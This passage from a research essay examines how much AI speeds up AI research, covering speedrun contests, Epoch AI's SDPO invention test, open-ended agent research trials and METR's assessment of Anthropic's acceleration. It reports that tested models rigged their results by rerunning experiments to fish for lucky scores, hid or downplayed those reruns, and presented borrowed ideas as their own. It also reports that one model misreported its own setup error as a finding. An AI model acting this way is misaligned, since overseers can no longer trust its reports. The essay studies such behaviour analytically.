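On these figures, a tireless engineer with little originality could have produced most of the progress, but only by importing ideas that others had invented. One record gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released software tool whose makers had done the difficult part. Easy imports also became scarcer. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. An AI that was good only at shallow improvements might therefore speed up research sharply at first and then slow down. The figures also understate the value of Muon,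 whose main benefit came outside the contest.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. All four were shallow or moderate in depth, and none was based on an invented idea. The most striking came from Station, an agent system that found the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because four records are too few and recent human records look similar. The official history also omits failed attempts, the agents' computing costs and how closely people guided them.

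The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's later estimate that people spent roughly 16 hours on each 1% speed-up, mostly on ideas that did not work. METR based this very uncertain figure on interviews with two leading contributors and on a model's estimates.

The company Prime Intellect has since run agents at much larger scale on a variant of the contest, in which they try to reach the target in fewer training steps by changing little except the optimizer and its settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. A later experiment, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, covered 18 models. Claude Fable 5 did best with 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the record. It was down to 3,010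 steps after a day and made about half its total gain after that, whereas the agents of 2024 had stalled within hours.

Prime Intellect gave the models no internet access in this experiment and found that they differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Speedruns therefore test research taste, at least in choosing among small changes with quick feedback. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

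### Epoch AI's test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which Epoch AI directly tested AI models' ability to invent. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each model received 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on. It had to think of an idea, implement it, analyse the results and decide when to stop. People supplied only the goal and the measure of success.

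Neither model came close to SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. In Owen's full report, Fable 5 achieved 2% of the human gain, which amounts to no improvement.

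Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When progress stalled, the models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance improve their scores. If chance moves a score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's average. The transcripts show that both models knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both also presented borrowed ideas as new. A company using such a researcher would have to check everything it reported, which would take up some of the time saved.

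The experiment set a high bar because SDPO worked and most human ideas don't. An average human team with the same budget might also have fallen well short. The experiment also covered only one task. Fable 5's result needs further caution because *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities at frontier AI research. The restriction can't have been complete, since Fable 5 came first in the speedrun, far ahead of Sol. The two models ranked in the opposite order on the two tests, though both tests are meant to measure research, so these few results don't justify treating research ability as one number.

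### When the answer has leaked

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

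The leak made high scores useless as evidence of invention, since the models could have remembered the answers. But it made low scores more informative, because a model that knows the answer and still can't reproduce the result has a problem with execution. Owen and Bye conclude that execution is still a bottleneck alongside ideas, which counts against the common view that models have mastered the engineering and lack only research taste.

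Leaks are often less obvious than a memorised paper. METR points out that starting agents from the latest NanoGPT record keeps them from copying earlier records, but their training data may still include useful ideas from the published literature. This is a flaw in a test of invention but matters much less in a test of usefulness, because human contestants also got most of their speed-up from other people's ideas.

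A model could also prove famous theorems but be unable to improve a training method. Such a model plainly reasons deeply and is perhaps very original. But mathematicians have already chosen the theorem, and a proof checker can judge each attempt with certainty and little compute. Testing a training idea takes hours of chip time and gives noisy results. The model may therefore lack the judgement to choose which experiments to run, or to tell a real gain from a lucky one. Its research ability, in the sense that matters for takeoff, is low. Astra is the nearest real case, since it held the ECI record until November and still could not match a training method it remembered. The theorems are still relevant to forecasts, because mathematics sometimes leads to better training. Muon, for example, grew out of research on a technique for handling matrices.

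### Two unpublished questions

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues went further than Epoch AI by giving agents no numerical target. They gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 one research question each, taken from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has drifted from what the model expects. Each agent had six days, rented GPUs, helper agents and several AI reviewing tools. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

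The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Kirgis and colleagues nonetheless found that the agents could do all the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, debugged GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and got past every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

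The agents failed on judgement. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent dismissed six approaches within 14 hours, using tests too small to rule out much, and then argued that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

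Taste, then, is probably several skills. The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents could not recognise a failing approach and start again. They might have scored well if they had been tested only on proposing promising ideas.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. Sol also made no new contribution and ran experiments that were too small, although it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days instead of leaving money unused. It honestly reported a negative result, whereas in Epoch AI's experiment the same model hid its reruns. The most likely reason for the difference is that Epoch AI gave the model a number to beat, but two cases are too few to be sure.

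The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harder to please. Conference reviewing is noisy, and when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. But this noise matters for borderline papers, and these two were far from the acceptance threshold. Anonymous review would not clearly have been better, because a developer can submit many generated papers and publicise only those accepted.

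### From a skill to a faster laboratory

Test results like these may still be a poor guide to how fast an AI company moves. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions rather than on steadily improving a defined score. If most of it resembles the NanoGPT speedrun, agents that are poor at open-ended research could still speed it up a great deal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI has said that Sol was given a loosely worded request and carried out the later stages of Luna's training. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

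Anthropic has said that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction. That percentage may overstate how close research is to full automation, because it gives the same weight to choosing a learning rate as to choosing next year's main project. If people still make the few decisions that determine how the company uses its chips, their research taste still determines much of its progress.

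Test scores can also overstate a model's usefulness. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written fixes that pass the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified. Any estimate of the speed-up should include the time it takes to find the bad fixes.

Tests can just as easily lead forecasters to underestimate how much AI speeds up research. In November 2026, a month after the models Epoch AI tested failed to match SDPO, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI's own work (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The two findings are compatible, because people can choose the experiments while agents do the engineering. A good test can show whether a model has a particular skill. To find out how much time the skill saves, a forecaster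 has to measure how many chips the laboratory has, how its staff spend their days and how much of the agents' work they have to redo.

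## Measures of how much AI speeds up AI research

In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). That same month, METR judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because researchers can work much faster while the models they build improve only somewhat faster. AI can also write most of a researcher's code without making that researcher much faster.

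### Share of work, labour uplift and pace of progress

The share of research work done by AI is the easiest to measure. Examples include the percentage of code that AI writes and the percentage of projects that it leads.

Labour uplift is how many times faster human researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now do with it. Under the definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a company with an uplift of 4 would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast. The speedup would have to apply to meetings and thinking as well as coding.

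The pace of progress is how fast AI capability improves, as a multiple of an earlier rate. METR calls it acceleration. If a model's score used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the pace is 2.

Suppose researchers spend 40 of every 100 hours on coding, and AI starts writing 90% of the code. People still write the rest and check the AI's work, so coding takes them 16 hours instead of 40. The same work now takes 76 hours, which is a labour uplift of 1.3. If chips for experiments matter as much as labour, algorithms then improve about 1.15 times as fast (the square root of 1.3). If better algorithms used to supply half of the growth in capability, and bigger training runs the other half, overall progress is only 7% faster, even though AI writes 90% of the code.

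Progress can also speed up without help from AI. The best ECI scores began rising faster in 2024, when AI did little AI research.

A high labour uplift may not keep progress fast. Park (2026), in *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가*, a Korean summary of METR's work, explains that research inputs have to keep growing to hold the pace steady, since discoveries get harder to make. If uplift jumped to 3 and stayed there, progress would speed up and then slow down. METR therefore pays more attention to how fast uplift is growing than to how large it is.

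### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The share was above 80% in mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. The securities filing puts the figure at over 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

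METR's Thomas Kwa has still tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies. Kwa (2026) finds that every standard economic model he tried gives researchers an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone, if each line is as good and concise as the code people wrote before 2025. Others at METR disagree. The condition about quality is the weak point, because an agent can easily produce three lines where a careful programmer would write one.

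Anthropic has also tried to measure whole pieces of research. The 26% figure for August 2026, mentioned earlier, comes from its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. It is an estimate of the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude had led under human supervision. Anthropic's own models rated the work, perhaps too leniently, but a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise.

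The rise is harder to translate into labour uplift, because "led" is a threshold. If AI's share of a typical project grows from 45% to 55%, a rater may start to classify the project as led by AI, although the human share has shrunk by less than a fifth. Many similar projects could cross that threshold within a few months. The figure clearly shows that Claude's role is growing, but a forecaster can't convert 26% into hours saved.

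### Asking people how much faster they are

Researchers' own estimates of their speed-up can be badly wrong, as METR found in a controlled trial in early 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that the trial covered 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on software projects they already knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

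The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the 19% slowdown is little evidence about the present. The misjudgement still matters because many later estimates of labour uplift come from asking people.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but its February 2026 update reports that as AI improved, many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most reluctant to give it up, so the experiment underestimates the average speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR calls the new data unreliable but thinks that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did a year earlier.

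Researchers who use logs of agents' work don't need volunteers willing to work without AI. According to METR's list of research notes, METR's Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts from its technical staff's coding sessions to look for an upper limit on productivity gains. Transcripts are better suited to estimating an upper limit than an average, because people also give agents tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and those tasks save no time.

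Company surveys have had more basic faults. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models could not automate research. METR reviewed that argument in May 2026 and objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

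The polls behind the 12-fold figure were even less rigorous. Brinsa reports that staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In the 2025 trial, developers' beliefs about their time were off by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their true speed-up would still be about 8. But nobody knows whether the error stays that small when people estimate much larger speed-ups, or when they compare today's work with memories of working without AI. Redwood Research thought even a fourfold uplift "very unlikely" when Anthropic reported one for its earlier Mythos model.

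### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR avoided some of these problems by looking at how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It published the results on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29 and occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. According to Park, the data Anthropic supplied included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. METR called this access "unprecedented", but its staff had to ask for each item, and Anthropic refused a few requests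 as too sensitive. METR's staff did not try out the unreleased models themselves.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny also notes that METR admitted it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

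The redactions are the main obstacle to checking the findings. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and published a shorter version, from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote of the speed-up that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

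Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. METR is less sure that progress has sped up on tasks that are harder to define, such as choosing next month's experiments or deciding whether a project has failed. Chan and Huamani (2026) call these tasks "messy" in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

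### The benchmark evidence

The most important evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's AECI scores, which rose 15 points per year until October 2025 and 29 points per year afterwards.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the period before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
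| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

The 95% interval allows only for error in each model's score, as Brinsa points out. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark questions is distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. The choice matters because nobody can directly observe whether ten points at the top of the scale represent as much improvement as ten points lower down. If the scale is stretched at the top, recent progress looks faster than it was.

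METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The Anthropic-only analysis may understate the company's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the first explanation is right, the real acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. METR added internal models to the graph, dating each from the day most employees could use it, and these models continued the steeper trend. Public models alone could also fit a single large jump, Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Mowshowitz reports that the extra models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

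A jump and a steeper trend could both have happened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that a pace of 1.6 to 1.7 then matched the data quite well. dprkay suspects that the pace was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. That would make the past year less dramatic but the outlook worse, because the pace would still be rising.

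The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's models may have begun to improve faster in late 2025 because the company got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did, rather than because AI was doing research. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's trend shows no such change in 2024, but it shows one of similar size in late 2025.

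This explanation fits the public scores well, and the public evidence can't rule it out. If it is right, Anthropic's pace should now stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did after its jump, whereas a feedback loop in which better models do more research should push the pace above 2.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

To attribute acceleration to AI, METR compares three growth rates: the historical rate, the current rate, and the rate Anthropic would have achieved in October 2026 without using AI. The last rate is counterfactual, so nobody can observe it.

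Park gives METR's made-up example of a quantity that used to double every year, now grows ninefold every year, and would triple every year without AI. For quantities that multiply, the relative speed of progress is the ratio of the logarithms of the growth factors. Progress is therefore log 9 / log 2, or 3.2, times as fast as it used to be, and log 9 / log 3, or 2, times as fast as it would be without AI. A company could correctly report both that the speed of progress had roughly tripled and that AI had doubled it.

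METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. It is confident that the company's training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. But other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, before AI's contribution grew, so the 80% applies to October 2026, not to all the extra progress of the past year.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now lets them try far more. This supports METR's guess, but dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, revealing only that it was something other than AI.

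On a simple reading, METR's two central estimates together imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. AECI scores now rise by 29 points a year, 14 more than they used to. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it adds about 11 points a year, and without it the scores would rise by about 18.

Tadepalli thinks AI's share falls below 50% once extra chips for experiments are counted. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is different from the computing power used to test ideas. At a share of 50%, AI would make Anthropic's progress about 1.3 times as fast as without AI.

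Part of this disagreement is about what to count. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused the purchase, and a METR-style comparison with a world without AI could fairly include it. The distinction still matters for takeoff because an AI company can start more copies of a model almost immediately, but it has to pay for new chips and wait for them.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

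Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, uses its main result to estimate labour uplift without relying on self-reported speedups. The calculation follows the steps of the example at the start of this section in reverse.

If overall progress doubles while training compute grows as before, all the extra growth has to come from algorithms, so they must improve more than twice as fast as before. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The figure depends on how much each input contributed in the past. If bigger training runs supplied half of earlier growth, algorithms must improve 3 times as fast, and if they supplied a third, 2.5 times. Cotra then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

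Next, Cotra assumes that finding better algorithms depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, this makes the pace of algorithmic progress proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. If compute doesn't change, labour must be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up, so progress that is 2 to 3 times faster requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

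The last step allows for discoveries getting harder. Suppose the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, and hiring 50% more researchers a year used to be just enough to keep progress steady. At twice the pace, discoveries get harder twice as fast, so research labour has to grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, each year. Hiring still provides a factor of 1.5, so AI has to provide the other 1.5. An uplift of 4 would have to reach 6 after a year to sustain that pace. At three times the pace, an uplift of 9 would have to reach about 20. Cotra's own estimate, which allows for several months of faster progress, is about 10, with much higher and lower values plausible.

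Cotra compares this to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same by hiring, because ten people working together produce much less than ten times what one person produces alone.

The squaring makes the estimate very sensitive to its inputs. The next table shows the labour uplift that the first two steps require, assuming training compute supplied half of earlier growth. The right-hand column adds a doubling of experiment compute beyond its usual growth, as Tadepalli's argument suggests.

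| Pace of overall progress due to AI | Uplift needed, experiment compute on trend | Uplift needed, experiment compute doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.6 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 12.5 |

METR would not find any of these paces surprising. A forecaster who accepts METR's report could therefore believe the uplift is almost nothing or 25, even before accounting for discoveries getting harder.

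The estimate also depends on the weight given to labour. Greenblatt's formula, with a labour exponent of 0.55, lowers Cotra's range of 4 to 9 to about 3.5 to 7.4. With an exponent of 0.3, the range would be about 10 to 39. If experiment compute were a strict bottleneck, no amount of labour would double the pace, so the acceleration would need another explanation.

Cotra finds it encouraging that the estimate of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. But one figure comes from emoji votes and the other has a wide range, so the agreement could easily be luck. A much safer conclusion is that AI has boosted researchers' labour considerably more than the pace of progress, unless the supply of chips also jumped.

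### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy uses a general measure to detect an effect on research. Its threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the pace of overall progress, with automated research as a plausible cause. Park notes that a footnote in the policy distinguishes doubled progress from doubled productivity per researcher.

In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. Benzinga (2026) adds that the company had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. The private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate only just below 2×. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the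 true figure exceeded 2×. METR calculated 1.97× from one of the indicators in the private version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Chan and Huamani report that METR also said publicly that the August document "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra argued that it already had.

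The estimated speedup depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the present rate of progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline. If Anthropic had earlier sustained 18 points a year, 29 points a year would be only 1.6 times as fast.

The policy's threshold is also easier to meet than "AI has doubled progress" suggests, because AI need not have caused the whole doubling. On the simple calculation above, Anthropic's progress is nearly twice as fast as its historical rate but only 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the company's August statement compared progress with and without AI, it could remain true even after the company crossed the threshold.

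A general score is useful here because it registers faster progress whether the cause is better coding, better ideas or more experiments. It can still miss a large change in research. Suppose AI tripled the pace of algorithmic progress just as training compute stopped growing. If algorithmic progress and compute growth had each supplied half of the growth in capability, overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast, and Anthropic would not cross the threshold. A general score also responds late, because it can't rise until the company has trained a better model.

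### What else companies could measure

Companies could reveal more about how AI's work leads to better models by publishing basic operating data. Records of how researchers spend their time would show whether AI has freed them for other work or left them checking code. The split of spending between salaries and computing power would show whether chips are replacing people, and the split of computing power between experiments and training would help settle Tadepalli's argument with METR. Outsiders also need headcount figures to separate the effect of AI from the effect of hiring.

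Tests could compare people working alone, AI working alone and people working with AI on the same research tasks. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams, human supervision would no longer be improving the results. Companies could also report how much effort goes into checking AI's work and how often the checks find serious faults, since fast research that someone has to redo adds little. They could share any figures they consider trade secrets with auditors or governments in confidence. METR also wants larger staff surveys with more detailed answer options.

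Outsiders can look for AI's effects in public records of discoveries. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined such records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery, according to METR's notes. Public records are easier to check than a redacted report, but they omit the algorithms that companies keep secret, which are the ones that help AI speed up AI research.

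Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI R&D tasks, named after the US government's occupational database O\*NET, could make measures of the share of work done by AI more precise. A company could rate each task separately, so outsiders could see whether AI was taking over the choice of experiments or only more of the coding. The company would also need to report how many hours people spend on each task. If AI did all but three of the tasks, and those three had previously taken a quarter of researchers' time, labour uplift could not exceed 4.

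## Why AI abilities advance at different rates in different domains

The few tasks that AI still can't do limit how much it speeds up a researcher, an accountant or a nurse. How long people keep those tasks depends on domain lag, the time between AI reaching a given level in one domain and reaching it in another. If AI could do a day's programming in 2026 and a day's bookkeeping in 2028, bookkeeping would lag programming by two years at that level.

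A lag can come from a gap in level, meaning that AI is worse at one domain today, or from a gap in rate, meaning that AI improves more slowly there. Suppose that time horizons in two domains double equally fast, but one horizon is 50 times shorter than the other. The lag is then

lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio of the horizons).

Two domains can improve at the same rate and still be years apart. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). If each doubling takes four months, the weaker domain is 23 months behind. If each takes 196 days, the doubling time that METR (2026) calculated for software tasks between 2019 and 2025, it is three years behind.

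A gap in rate has worse consequences, because the slower domain's lag grows as the target rises. In the next table, both domains start with a one-hour horizon, but one domain's horizon doubles every four months and the other's every 20 months.

| Target horizon | Fast domain | Slow domain | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 year | 5 years | 4 years |
| 64 hours | 2 years | 10 years | 8 years |
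| 512 hours | 3 years | 15 years | 12 years |

A test of today's models would show no difference between these two domains. To distinguish a difference in current ability from a difference in rate of progress, a forecaster needs at least two measurements in each domain, taken some time apart.

### Time horizons by domain

The widest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks.

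| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable, because METR used a different method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

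METR put AI's level of ability in computer use about two years behind its level in the intellectual domains, as the formula above would suggest. In self-driving, the gap was in the rate of improvement, which was slower. Video questions fit neither pattern, because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones, so length was a poor guide to difficulty.

These estimates are rough. Most of the benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR often had to assume that success falls with task length as it does in METR's own software suite. But METR (2026) puts the usual error in a horizon at about a factor of two in either direction, with larger errors for recent models. Such errors are much too small to explain a fiftyfold gap.

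The choice of domains is a bigger problem. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. Researchers may also prefer to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, use skills that these benchmarks hardly test. The table therefore probably understates how uneven AI abilities are across the economy.

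Computer use has since improved a lot. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of one of METR's computer-use benchmarks, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report similar progress in the strategy video game Slay the Spire, which models play by clicking on the screen. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Nobody has converted these results into time horizons, but computer use now looks more like a weak domain catching up than one that had stalled.

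### A large gap inside software engineering

Lags also occur within a single profession. Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from Redwood Research, covers software projects that need few new ideas and that a computer can check quickly and cheaply. One example is writing a replacement for an existing program, where the original shows the correct output. In March 2026 Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon on such projects was between a month and several years of human work. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, while Greenblatt had expected only about 4 times.

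Greenblatt also thinks horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Horizons on easily checked software projects would then be 40 to 60 times longer than on ordinary company tasks. If horizons double every three and a half months, the ordinary tasks lag by about a year and a half. The lag could be growing, since Greenblatt believes progress on the easily checked projects has become faster than exponential.

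The estimate rests partly on Greenblatt's own trials, which used the same agent software on very different jobs. On two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On an AI research problem that was also easy to check, but where people had already found the obvious improvements, it made the equivalent of a few days' to a little over a week's progress. It kept adjusting details when it needed a better idea. Three projects chosen by one person can't establish the size of the gap, and Greenblatt has not said exactly what they were, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

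The 20-fold figure applies only to 50% reliability. Greenblatt predicted that at the end of 2026 the time horizon on these projects would be years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%.

### Paid office work and mathematics

Epoch AI has tested models on jobs that it pays its own staff to do. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and attempted each task once without help.

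*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but an editor would have rejected or returned every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models. In November, Hong tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which also fell short of the standard.

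An AI that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it doesn't yet meet may be the hard ones. But AI has already changed some of the work. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

Mathematics has moved much faster. The best score on Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The newsletter Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version fourteen months later. But the same model misread its own failed experiment.

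The two percentages still aren't on a common scale. Office tasks mix easy requirements with hard ones, so scores on them rise more gradually than scores on questions that are all about equally hard. The contrast shows that AI ability differs greatly between mathematics and office work, but it is weaker evidence that ability is improving at different rates in the two domains.

A much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found fairly even progress. It collected over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 work tasks, and found little evidence that AI improves by sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks rather than gradually on many at once. But it included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, which leaves out many of the domains where AI is weakest. And even if AI improves at a similar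 rate everywhere, it can still reach a professional standard in some jobs years before others.

### Causes of the lags

Researchers have proposed several causes, which are hard to separate because a domain that is favourable to AI in one respect tends to be favourable in most others. For example, a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem, a wrong answer does no harm, and solving the problem requires no knowledge of a particular workplace. Driving a car, by contrast, is difficult for AI in almost every respect.

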